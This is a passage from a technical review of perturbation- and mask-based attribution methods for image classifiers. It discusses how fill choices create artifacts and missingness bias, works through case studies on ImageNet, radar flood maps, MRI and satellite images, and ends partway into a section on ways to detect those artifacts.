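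The filter has no strength setting to tune, and the resulting masks can select individual pixels. It needs access to the network's internal layers, whereas an ordinary mask search needs only the gradient at the input. *HyenaPixel* applies FGVis to several architectures. As further safeguards, it normalises the gradient, clamps mask values between 0 and 1 and adds noise to the input. The maps for transformers were smoother and denser than those for older convolutional networks, and also highlighted areas with little detail, such as the roof of a house. Such maps could reflect how transformers work or artifacts that the safeguards missed.

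Elliott and colleagues don't use a mask. They change the pixels directly and minimise

(margin − T)² + λ′ × change in internal responses + λ × change in pixels

The margin is the target class's score minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means the classifier's prediction has changed. T is −2, λ′ is 10,000 and λ is 1. Both changes are measured as sums of squared differences. The middle term, the perceptual-distance penalty, discourages edits that barely affect the pixels but greatly alter activations in the network's intermediate layers. The attribution map is the size of the change at each pixel, blurred to highlight regions.

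Elliott and colleagues used these maps to draw boxes around objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the boxes with human annotations. With the best threshold for each method, the perceptual penalty alone reduced the error modestly, from 46% to 43%. A variant that also multiplied the map by the image gradient reached 41%, compared with 48% for Grad-CAM and 52% for extremal perturbations. They chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 validation images, which appear to be half of the test set, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

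The penalty concentrates the edits on objects, but they remain imperceptible. The map therefore still shows where a small adversarial change works best, which may differ from where the classifier would lose evidence if the object disappeared.

### Mask methods from 2026

SEAMS, from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searches for a preservation mask with one value per pixel and no smoothness penalty. It tries to prevent artifacts by making the edited image unpredictable. The objective is

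average of |g(edited image) − g(original image)|² + 2α

where g is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, and α is a budget that limits how much of the image stays visible. At each step, SEAMS makes four new fills from the same photograph by combining a heavily blurred copy with a rotated, swirled and recoloured one. It then randomly crops, rotates, blurs and recolours the edited image before running the classifier. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions is unlikely to survive all of this.

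The distorted copy makes up a fraction α of the fill at a fully hidden pixel, and the blurred copy makes up the rest. This fraction, the budget, starts at 0.25. For class probabilities on a small vision transformer, it ended at an average of 0.017 over ten images, so the final fill was about 98% blur.

The finished masks depend on that blur. For the same ten images, the average class probability was 0.934 with a blurred fill and 0.682 with a grey one. The probability for an image of a spaniel fell from 0.93 to 0.34. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to context that remains visible in the blur. They acknowledge that the selected pixels are sufficient only in combination with the fill, which a reader who looks at the mask alone could easily miss.

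SEAMS scored higher than iGOS++, another method that optimises masks, and extremal perturbations in two tests on a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The first test removed pixels from the least to the most important and replaced them with the average colour. The area under the probability curve, where higher is better, was 68.1 for SEAMS, 59.3 for iGOS++ and 55.7 for extremal perturbations. The second test kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings. The average class probability was 74.2% for SEAMS, 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for extremal perturbations.

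A control in the appendix makes the second result less impressive. On the smaller transformer, SEAMS scored 58.8%, but keeping a random 10% of pixels scored 51.6%. Keeping a central box scored 13.5%. Scattered pixels do well because interpolation can reconstruct much of the image between them. The test therefore favours scattered masks over the compact regions that extremal perturbations select, whether or not either kind contains artifacts.

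The transfer test is more informative. Masks made for the small transformer scored 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network not used to make them, compared with 43.9% for random pixels. Masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 60.3% on the transformer, compared with 51.6% for random pixels. The masks therefore contain some evidence that both networks can use. The test doesn't rule out artifacts that affect both networks, but patterns specific to one network can't explain the whole advantage over random pixels.

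*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* instead trains the classifier together with a network that generates the masks. The classifier trains on both complete and masked images, so its training data includes noise-filled regions. A total-variation penalty keeps the masks smooth, and a second penalty compares the distribution of mask values with a target concentrated near 0 and 1. Like the sorting rule in extremal perturbations, the second penalty addresses a weakness of simple area penalties, which a uniformly dimmed image can satisfy.

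On ImageNet, an ordinary classifier reached 70.2% accuracy, while the jointly trained one reached 69.8% on complete images and 68.0% on masked images. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 75.5%, 73.8% and 67.0%. The target distribution has an average of 0.29, but in a test on 500 ImageNet photographs the masks averaged about 0.5, so the classifier still received about half of each image.

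In the same test, the masks did slightly better than occlusion maps of the same classifier, with a deletion area of 16.0% against 18.7% and an insertion area of 57.5% against 57.2%. Both tests used the kind of noise the classifier had trained on. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar fills, but the results don't show how the maps would perform with another fill.

Joint training also creates a new way for class information to leak. The mask generator receives the complete image, and the classifier can learn to associate mask shapes with classes. A correct answer on a masked image therefore doesn't prove that the visible content was enough to identify the class. The method also can't explain an existing classifier without retraining it.

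### Lost sharpness and missed small features

Dabkowski and Gal observe that optimising a mask separately for each image requires a large total-variation penalty, which makes the mask blurry and imprecise. Their masking network produces sharper outlines, but it must be trained separately for each classifier.

The 28 × 28 mask has a similar limitation. If Fong and Vedaldi's search deletes a single 8 × 8 block, the blur that follows reduces the deletion to at most about a third of full strength, even at the centre. To remove a small feature completely, the mask must also remove much of what surrounds it.

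Fong and Vedaldi report that their method often missed very small objects, and they attribute this to the area and total-variation penalties. On about 20,000 COCO photographs, the highest point of their map fell on the right object 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a sliding disc with a blurred fill. They hadn't expected the method to do particularly well on this test, because a minimal deletion may cover only part of an object or a misleading cue elsewhere.

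Extremal perturbations have clearer outlines, but the regions they select still have a minimum size. The smallest region in the main experiments covers 5% of the image, equivalent to a 50 × 50 pixel square. For COCO, where objects are smaller, Fong and colleagues reduced the minimum to 1.8%, or about 30 × 30 pixels.

The same restrictions can hide a classifier's real dependence on fine detail. If the classifier recognises a fabric by a weave two pixels wide, a smooth mask can't remove the threads and leave the gaps between them. The mask blurs the whole patch, so the map looks the same as if the classifier had used the patch's colour or shape.

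## How far do artifacts change explanations made with ordinary masks?

Artifacts can still cause problems with a sliding square, RISE or LIME, even though the masks are not optimised to mislead as much as possible. The fill can change the attribution map, and it can also change which attribution method scores best on a deletion or insertion test, even if every map stays the same.

### Black patches and crossword puzzles

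In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for a systematic shift of predictions towards certain classes, caused by how a method represents missing regions. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on ImageNet and tested both on 10,000 validation images. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from each image; a 224 × 224 image contains 196 such patches. They painted the patches black for the ResNet-50. For the transformer, they dropped the patches' tokens, the vectors that represent them inside the network, so it received no fill.

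With a random half of the patches black, the ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For a photograph of a flatworm, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". The ResNet-50 seems to have classified the mask, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments with scattered patches.

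The ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. Those patches tend to show background, so lost content can't easily explain the changes. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones according to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, while the transformer's new predictions stayed related to its original ones.

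This comparison changes both the network and the method of removing patches. To separate the two effects, the researchers also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. The transformer still had much less missingness bias than the ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Some of the difference therefore comes from the network itself, so results for convolutional networks may overstate the problem for transformers.

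Jain and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random. As patches were removed, it kept its original predictions much longer than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. The visible patches must therefore have contained enough evidence for a ResNet-50 to recognise many of the images, but the ordinary one did not use that evidence.

The bias was similar when black was replaced with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or noise (a random colour for every pixel). Blur reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly identify the subject of a completely blurred image, so the improvement may partly come from content that the blur left visible. Very large patches also reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias also appeared with irregular superpixels and in tests with VGG-16, Inception v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist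 adversarial examples.

In another experiment, they blacked out people in 21,634 photographs from COCO and checked which other objects the networks still found. The list of objects changed more for the ResNet-50 than for the transformer with dropped tokens. A test that uses black fill could therefore overestimate how much a network relies on people to recognise other objects.

### LIME with eight fill colours

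Missingness bias can affect every coefficient in LIME's regression. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on 1,000 masked versions of each image for each of eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue to zero or full strength. For every pair of colours, they compared the patches with the highest coefficients.

They compared selections using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both selections divided by the number in at least one. If two maps each select 20 patches and share ten, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. Two random selections of 20 from 196 patches share about two on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. For the ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours were almost as inconsistent as random ones.

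Here the maps themselves changed. Some of the disagreement may come from sampling, because a regression that estimates 196 coefficients from 1,000 masked images is noisy. Two runs with the same fill colour but different random masks would show how much of it does, but the researchers don't report this comparison. The transformer with dropped tokens gave perfectly consistent explanations only because it never received a fill colour.

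A second experiment removed the highest-ranked patches and recorded how often the prediction changed. It compared four explanations: the network's own, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from the other type of network, and a random one. On the ResNet-50, the prediction changed at about the same rate with all four. On the transformer, its own explanation had the largest effect, the one from the other transformer had the second largest, and the remaining two had little effect.

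These results don't prove that the ResNet-50's explanations were random, because the test also painted patches black. Black patches almost anywhere changed that network's predictions, so even a perfect map would have been hard to distinguish from other maps. On the ResNet-50 retrained with black patches, the network's own explanation outperformed the others. This suggests that the test was part of the problem, although the retrained network also produced new explanations.

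The researchers also optimised masks on a 14 × 14 grid with Fong and Vedaldi's method. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the same test couldn't distinguish these masks from random ones either.

### What can disagreement between fills prove?

Suppose two fills hide the same region and produce the edited images E₁ and E₂. The evidence lost, f(x) − f̄, doesn't depend on the fill, so the two recorded drops differ only by the introduced evidence:

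[f(x) − f(E₁)] − [f(x) − f(E₂)] = [f(E₂) − f̄] − [f(E₁) − f̄]

If the two scores differ, at most one of them can equal f̄, so at least one fill introduced evidence, but we can't tell which from the difference alone. Equal scores don't prove that the fills are neutral, because black and very dark grey could mislead a classifier in the same way.

This reasoning works best for fills that hide the content completely. Blurring a region or shuffling its pixels leaves some of the original information, so results for blur and black may differ only because blur removed less. The reasoning also assumes that f̄ is the right reference, which proponents of the interventional view reject.

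Evidence for something the hidden region never showed is a clearer sign of an artifact, and recognizing it requires no comparison between fills. One example is the ResNet-50's "crossword puzzle" for a flatworm. These were ordinary networks, but a developer could also build a model to behave differently on perturbed inputs than on normal ones.

### Eleven fills in the deletion test

Picard and colleagues, whose linear model showed that the fill can determine which attribution map is best, ran the same kind of comparison on real networks. They made maps of a ResNet50's predictions with over 15 attribution methods, scored them on more than 2,000 ImageNet images, and then varied only the fill in the deletion test.

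| Kind of fill | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, the dataset's average, the image's average, the median colour, a random colour |
| Noise | Uniform values from 0 to 1, normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| Shuffled pixels | Across the whole image, within a small area |
| Altered frequencies | Shuffled strengths, shuffled phases |

The methods' ranking varied greatly with the fill, although the maps were the same. Picard and colleagues point out that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method. Deletion rankings were just as unstable for a vision transformer, which they tested with nine fills and 6,000 explanations.

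They also gave a ResNet50 images made entirely of fill. The network confidently predicted a class for most of the eight fills tested. This is better evidence of an artifact than a changed ranking, because the images contained no objects. Still, a patch of the same fill inside a photograph could affect the network differently than a whole image of it.

### Why does the insertion ranking look stable?

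The insertion test ranked the methods much more consistently on the ResNet50, across the same 11 fills and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues argue that this consistency is misleading, because 80% of the insertion score comes from strongly out-of-distribution images. They report that 80% of the deletion score comes from images still close to the training data.

They appear to have chosen the 80% cut-off for the analysis. They marked the steps that together contribute 80% of the area under each curve and checked how unusual the images in those steps were. Part of the contrast comes from the shapes of the curves. For example, a deletion score might fall in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.02 over the first fifth of the steps and then stay there, while an insertion score rises from 0.02 to 0.9 over the same steps and stays there. The first 15% of the steps would then contribute 80% of the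 deletion area, but it would take the first 82% to contribute 80% of the insertion area. Many of those insertion steps use images that are still mostly fill.

Picard and colleagues suggest that the insertion test gives the best score to the map that restores a recognisable image in the fewest steps, regardless of the fill. That would explain the stable ranking, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. On the transformer, the insertion ranking depended more on the fill, so its stability on the ResNet50 may not be typical.

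Symmetric Relevance Gain combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues tested it with ten fills and 12 attribution methods and found that the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill. The measure's designers had found stable rankings, which Picard and colleagues attribute to a lack of fills that remove much information.

### Removing information or staying in distribution

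A good fill should remove the content without making the image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Picard and colleagues measure removal by how far the network's logits fall as the fill spreads over the image. They score how out-of-distribution the edited image is with Deep-kNN, which measures the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image.

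They found that none of the existing fills both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. The fills that removed information more effectively pushed the images further from that data.

Picard and colleagues reject inpainting networks for evaluation, although these could produce more familiar images. They give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. The deletion test removes the snow first, and the inpainting network paints it back in. When the test later removes the dog, the network fills that area with snow too, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

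The first half of this example is less damaging than it seems if f̄ is the reference. Given the surroundings, the missing area probably contains snow, so painting snow there gives the correct average. The objection is stronger for someone who wants to know what the classifier uses. They also show two very different masks, one of which selects random pixels, that lead to nearly the same inpainted image and would therefore get similar deletion scores.

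### A fill for one particular model

Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should depend on the model but not on the image. They create one by searching for an image that produces no features in the network's penultimate layer:

minimise ‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖² over φ

Here h gives the penultimate layer's features, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image from waves of different frequencies. The search keeps the strengths of the waves, r, at the dataset average and changes only their phases, φ, which determine how the waves line up. If all the features reach zero, the logits equal the final layer's bias terms, which don't depend on the image.

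The resulting images differed greatly between the nine ImageNet networks tested, so an image that contains no evidence for one network can contain evidence for another. On the ResNet50, the new fill balanced removing information and staying in distribution better than existing fills did.

Both measures favour this fill because of how they are defined. Setting the features to zero removes the image's contribution to the logits, which is close to what the removal measure records. It also limits the out-of-distribution score, because the distance from zero to the nearest training image can't exceed the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. An image can score well on the out-of-distribution measure without looking like anything in the training data.

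The search makes the complete image neutral, but a deletion test usually pastes in only part of it. That part has a boundary with the photograph and can combine with the visible content to produce new features. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may also fail to find the best solution.

### Flood detection from radar images

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied how the fill changes explanation maps for a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. The network, a U-Net trained on part of a collection of about 450 images, labels each pixel as water or background. For each edited patch, they measured the average drop in water probability across the area the network had labelled water, excluding the patch itself. A positive value means the patch supported the water prediction.

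They compared five fills: the lowest value in the radar channel, the average value of the background, a random constant based on nearby pixels, a patch from another image, and the same patch with its pixels shuffled. The choice of fill could reverse the map. The table shows this for one group of scenes with large areas of water, mainly wide rivers.

| Fill | Water patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
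| Lowest channel value | Mostly positive, but smaller | Positive and larger |
| Background average | Positive | Negative |
| Shuffled pixels | Negative | Positive |

With the background average as the fill, water supports the prediction and the background counts against it. Shuffling gives the opposite result for the same scenes. The choice of fill therefore changes the map, but this doesn't prove that either fill created an artifact. Shuffling keeps the brightness values and destroys their arrangement, so it tests something different from replacing water with background.

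The contrast may differ in size in other scenes. Schlegel and Hänsch grouped the images partly by the maps made with the background average, so images in the same group have similar responses to that fill. In another group with large areas of water, both fills gave water negative values.

Three of the fills produced similar maps. Most of the dataset is background, so the random constants and the patches from other images often looked like background, and their averaged maps approached those made with the background average. Agreement between these fills is therefore weak evidence that any of them is neutral.

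Filling with the lowest channel value has the same problem as green paint in a photograph. Water usually returns little of the radar signal and looks dark, so a very dark patch can resemble it. The Dice score measures how well the predicted water matches the reference. In the deletion test, maps made with this fill typically had an area under the Dice curve above 0.7. The score stayed high until late in the test, which suggests that the background regions the maps ranked highest mattered little.

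An earlier version of the test gave more direct evidence of an artifact. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to regions, the network consistently labelled them water, whatever they had shown, and didn't reliably detect the real water. The researchers therefore switched to replacing water with the background average and background with the water average. This avoids biasing every altered region towards water, but it deliberately adds evidence for the other class.

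### Breast MRI

In the flood study the fill changed the maps, whereas *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) kept the maps fixed and changed the fill in the test. Its network classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans. The "black" and "white" fills are values ten standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of the test scans. The study also tried filling with each scan's lowest value, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the selected patches.

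The table shows the area under the deletion curve for four of the methods and a random map. Lower is better.

| Map | Black | White | Lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

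With black fill, the best method beat the random map by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random map by 0.176. The top two methods swapped ranks between black and white fill, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the swap is weak evidence. The smaller lead over the random map with black fill is much clearer evidence.

With black fill, the random map scored 0.355. This is close to one third, the average score of a network that gives every edited scan the same three probabilities, if the test measures confidence in the true class and weights the classes equally. This suggests that even a small amount of black made the network's output depend little on the rest of the scan.

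Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed fills make the methods look similar to random masking, probably because the edited scans are so far out of distribution. Their results support this for black, less so for white, and hardly at all for the lowest value, which separated the best method from random masking by 0.153. A realistic intensity seems to matter more here than whether the fill is constant. The study covers one task and a fairly weak classifier, so the sizes of these gaps may differ in other settings.

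### Satellite scenes and AI-generated photographs

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) gives an example from satellite images that can each have several labels. In one image, a classifier's probability for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99 after a black patch covered part of the farmland. An occlusion map would therefore show the hidden farmland as evidence against that label.

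Classifiers of this kind normally calculate the probability of each label separately, so losing evidence for a competing label can't by itself explain the rise. The black patch may have added evidence for "agricultural land" or covered details that counted against it. With most of the image black, the probability was still 0.38. This example uses one image and one fill, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

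Klotz and colleagues also point out that zero can be physically meaningless in a satellite image. For example, some near-infrared radiation is always present, so a zero in that channel doesn't represent an empty region. LIME has a separate difficulty with large land areas, because if a class covers most of the image, hiding a few segments barely changes the prediction. The regression then gives the segments nearly equal importance, even if the fill is neutral.

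Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested explanation maps for a detector that identifies AI-generated photographs in product reviews. Their test removes the regions that a map ranks highest and compares the drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. They normally filled the removed regions with blur. On an early version of the detector, filling them with the average value of each colour channel instead reversed the sign of the superpixel-based methods' advantage over the random map.

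Again, the maps were the same and only their evaluation had changed. The reversal is also hard to interpret, because that version of the detector labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real and no method had shown a clear advantage over a random map. A small change in a nearly constant output could reverse the sign. With a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on edited photographs and eight on fully generated ones. Kuturin and colleagues tested that detector only with blur, so a second fill might change this result too.

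Even a realistic fill can contain strong evidence for this detector. Kuturin and colleagues ruled out filling regions with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, because it would add the traces that the detector looks for.

### Vision-language models

These six studies cover networks that choose from fixed labels, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. None of them tests a current vision-language model that answers questions in words. Goldshmidt's experiments with PixelSHAP included GPT-4o and other vision-language models, but they compared mask shapes, and newer models have since appeared. The drift towards "crossword puzzle" may also differ in a model that can reply that part of the picture is hidden.

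## How can artifacts be detected?

Nobody can measure the introduced evidence, f(E) − f̄, exactly, because the average over plausible contents, f̄, is unknown. Several checks can still reveal this evidence or limit its size. They require anywhere from one run of the classifier to thousands of edited images.

### Classify the fill alone

If a fill contains no evidence for any class, the classifier should be undecided when the fill covers the whole image. One can check this by running the classifier on a full-size image of the fill and looking at the top classes. For a noise fill, the check needs several samples.

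Picard and colleagues found confident predictions for most of the eight fills they tested this way. They expect a neutral fill to give all classes nearly equal logits, so with 1,000 classes each probability would be about 0.001. If a grey image gives "window screen" a probability of 0.6, every map for that class that uses a grey fill is suspect. Probability maps for other classes that use this fill are also suspect, because a higher logit for "window screen" lowers the other classes' probabilities.

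Equal logits are the right standard only if all classes are equally common. When the fill hides everything, f̄ is the classifier's average output over all images. If a scan classifier's average probability for "healthy" is 0.9, a neutral fill should also give about 0.9, and a probability of 0.5 would suggest that the fill has introduced evidence for disease.

To check whether a blurred fill leaves any content behind, one can blur the whole image and measure the classifier's accuracy. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, require this accuracy to be very close to zero. They tried different blur strengths on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and chose σ = 14, which turns an image into a colour gradient.

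A fill that passes the test can still cause artifacts when it covers a patch of a photograph, and a fill that fails may have little effect if the patch is small.

### Repeat the map with other fills and seeds

Recomputing a map with a different fill should show whether it depends on the fill. If a fill is random, the comparison also requires an estimate of how much the result varies between samples. Suppose hiding a region with noise lowers the class probability by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over ten samples. The standard error of the average is then about 0.013. If a grey fill lowers the probability by only 0.05, the difference of 0.25 is too large to attribute to chance. With only one noise sample, a difference of 0.05 between the fills could easily be due to variation between samples.

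Schlegel and Hänsch repeated each of their random fills several times and averaged the maps. They also describe work by Krishna and colleagues (2024), who check whether two explanations have the same important features, in the same order and with the same signs. All three comparisons are useful here because maps from two fills can rank regions in the same order but differ in which regions count against the class.

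For their flood maps, Schlegel and Hänsch also compared where the importance was concentrated. They calculated each pixel's distance from the water's edge, with negative values inside the water. For each fill, they counted the pixels with each combination of distance and importance, then averaged the counts over the images. If two fills have similar distributions, the importance lies at similar distances from the water's edge, even if the maps differ pixel by pixel. The same method would work with the distance from an object's outline in a photograph.

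When explanations made with different fills disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which fill is faulty. Krishna and colleagues also warn that explanations can agree and all be wrong. Agreement is most convincing when it comes from fills such as blur, noise and content from other photographs, which are likely to fail in different ways.

### Hide a region that doesn't matter

If a region contributes nothing beyond what the rest of the image implies, f(x) equals f̄ and the evidence lost is zero. The recorded drop is then

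f(x) − f(E) = −[f(E) − f̄]

which is the introduced evidence with its sign reversed. In the earlier sky example, the drop of 4 points directly measures an artifact of −4.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) set irrelevant regions of a brain MRI scan to zero. A vision transformer that had correctly found a tumour in the original scan changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, predictions also shifted towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided hiding the central patches most likely to contain a tumour.

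It is hard to know which regions are irrelevant to the classifier. A radiologist may consider the edge of a scan unimportant, but the network could have learned to use a scanner marking there. Some of the drop in score after perturbing the edge would then come from losing real evidence. One way to test whether a region matters is to replace it with several natural alternatives, such as sky from other photographs. If the score barely changes, the region probably contributes little, though pasted content can have effects of its own.

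If no suitable region is available, random pixels can serve as a rough control. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the score for random pixel selection as a lower bound to estimate the impact of out-of-distribution images, and measures how far each attribution method's score is from that bound. If a map barely outperforms random selection, the test doesn't show whether the map is poor or the fill has overwhelmed the classifier. Replacing random pixels also removes some evidence, so the effect isn't purely an artifact.

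The result for one irrelevant region doesn't carry over exactly to the rest of the image, because the artifact varies with the background.

### Simplify an optimised mask

An optimised mask can turn small differences between pixels into an adversarial pattern. Removing those differences and testing the mask again shows whether its effect depends on them.

Fong and Vedaldi blurred their finished masks further, then set every value to 0 or 1 according to a threshold. They varied the threshold from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 usually produced masks that covered the part the original mask had identified. They applied the simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet images with constant, noise and blurred fills, although they had used only blur to find the original masks.

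The near-invisible mask from the earlier linear example shows why this works. Its values are all 0.98 or 1, so they remain above 0.95 after blurring and become 1 at every threshold. The simplified mask deletes nothing, and the class probability returns to its original value. A mask that does delete a region of the image still deletes most of that region after simplification.

To compare images, Fong and Vedaldi normalise the class probability as

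p′ = (p − p₀) / (p₀ − p_b)

where p is the probability with the simplified mask, p₀ the original probability and p_b the probability when the whole image is blurred. As printed, the formula gives 0 for the original image and −1 for the fully blurred one. If the three probabilities are p = 0.3, p₀ = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the result is −0.75, so the mask causes three quarters of the drop that blurring everything would cause.

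For all three fills, the scores fell quickly as the threshold rose. This is good evidence that most of the masks didn't depend on fine patterns or on one particular fill. But a higher threshold also deletes more of the image, which would eventually lower the score for almost any mask. A fair control is a mask of the same area and shape placed elsewhere in the image.

Another of their experiments comes closer to such a control. They drew the tightest box around the region that each attribution method selected, blurred the box and measured the drop in the classifier's score. On average, their method needed the smallest boxes to remove 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score. In one photograph of a truck, editing a box based on their mask greatly reduced the score for the truck, while editing a box on the rear bumper, which another method had highlighted, raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

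A simplified mask can fail the test even if the original mask didn't rely on artifacts, because blurring also destroys a correct selection of fine detail. Passing the test doesn't rule out broader artifacts, such as those from the mask's outline.

### Crop to the preserved region

Cropping tests whether the selected region supports the prediction without any fill. Dabkowski and Gal find the tightest rectangle that contains the whole region, resize it to the classifier's input size and calculate

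s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the image, p is the softmax probability of the class for the crop, and the logarithms are natural. Lower values are better. For example, a = 0.25 and p = 0.9 give −1.39 + 0.11, or about −1.28. The floor of 0.05 stops tiny areas from dominating the measure, so the best possible value is about −3.0.

For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the average was 0.284 for the dataset's annotated boxes and 0.318 for Dabkowski and Gal's masking network. A plain gradient map averaged 0.451, a central box covering half the image averaged 0.645, and the whole image averaged 1.366.

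The combined value can hide a failure because a smaller area compensates for a lower probability. A crop with an area of 0.05 and a probability of only 0.2 scores −1.39, which is better than −1.28, although the classifier no longer strongly supports the class. A reader checking one map therefore needs the area and the probability as well as the combined value.

Area can dominate the results, as Brocki and Chung found with a ResNet-50. They took the top 20% of pixels in each map, ignored the most extreme positions and cropped to the rest, without applying the minimum area.

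| Map | Share of image in the crop | Average class score | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.813 | 0.617 | 0.275 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.808 | 0.617 | 0.269 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.586 | 0.610 | −0.040 |
| Random | 0.957 | 0.611 | 0.449 |

Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients before averaging them. The class scores are almost identical, so the ranking mainly reflects how compact the maps are. The ranking also depends on how the region is defined. When Brocki and Chung instead selected pixels with at least 20% of the map's highest importance, Integrated Gradients (0.126) moved ahead of SmoothGrad (0.146).

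For a single preservation mask, a probability of 0.95 for the masked image but 0.10 for the crop would be a clear warning. The classifier's confidence may have come from the fill or the mask's shape, but the crop could also have scored low because it removed useful context or stretched the object.

A successful crop shows that the rectangle contains enough evidence, but it doesn't confirm the mask's exact pixels, because the rectangle also restores everything the mask had hidden between them. This makes the test almost useless for a scattered mask. The crop around the random map above kept 95.7% of the image, so the classifier still recognised the object.

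### Compare class frequencies

Missingness bias shifts predictions towards certain classes, so it should appear in the class frequencies over many images. Sridhar and colleagues hide each feature at random with a fixed probability and count the top predictions. They compare the counts using KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

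D = Σ q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

where q_c is the frequency of class c with masking and p_c its frequency without. Identical frequencies give zero. If two classes change from 50% each to 80% and 20%, the result is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The measure becomes infinite if the classifier predicts a class only for masked images. With 1,000 classes and a small sample, a single prediction of "crossword puzzle" could cause this. Adding a small count to every class avoids the problem, and listing the classes whose frequency rose most makes the result easier to interpret. Sridhar and colleagues test many masking rates because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

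Removing evidence can also change the frequencies of the predicted labels, even when the fill introduces no new evidence. Suppose 50 of 100 scans show a tumour, and random masks completely cover the tumour in 30 of them. An ideal classifier recognises the other 20. The remaining 80 scans look the same to it, and 30 of them contain a hidden tumour, so it gives each a tumour probability of 30/80, or 0.375, and labels them all "healthy". The share of scans labelled "healthy" rises from 50% to 80%, a divergence of 0.19 nats.

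The average probability avoids this problem. In the example it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, the same as before masking. The reason is that f̄ is itself an average over what the hidden region could contain. If the masks are chosen without regard to the images, averaging f̄ over the whole dataset gives the average of f(x). Therefore

average of f(E) − average of f(x) = average introduced evidence

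If the average probability of "healthy" rises from 0.50 to 0.70 after random masking, the fill has added an average bias of 0.20 towards that class. The same subtraction works for logits. It requires a representative sample of all the images, not only those of one class, and it fails for masks that an explanation method has fitted to each image.

This comparison measures a property of the fill and the classifier, so it can't show whether a particular map is wrong. Positive and negative artifacts in different images can also cancel, so an average of zero is weaker evidence against artifacts than a large shift is for them.

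### Measure the distance from the training data

Deep-kNN, which Picard and colleagues use to score how unfamiliar an edited image is, compares images by a network's internal features. They use the distance to the single nearest training image:

d(E) = smallest value of ‖z(E) − z(xᵢ)‖ over all training images xᵢ

where z gives the network's internal features. These come from the classifier under study because an image can look odd to a person but be familiar to the network, or the reverse.

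An edited image's distance is hard to interpret on its own, but it can be compared with the distances of ordinary photographs that weren't in the training set. If 99% of these photographs have a distance below 14 and the edited image has a distance of 25, the edited image is clearly unusual. Repeating the measurement as a mask grows, as Picard and colleagues did, shows at what mask size the images leave the normal range.

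The check requires access to the network's features and training data, so outsiders can't run it on a model they can only query. For ImageNet, it also requires storing features for more than a million images.

A large distance shows that the input is unfamiliar to the classifier, but the score may still be correct. Artifacts can also occur when the distance is small. For example, a photograph covered with a grid of black squares could have features close to those of crossword puzzles in the training set. Its distance would then be small, even though the mask adds strong evidence for the wrong class.

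### Measure confidence in the reference class

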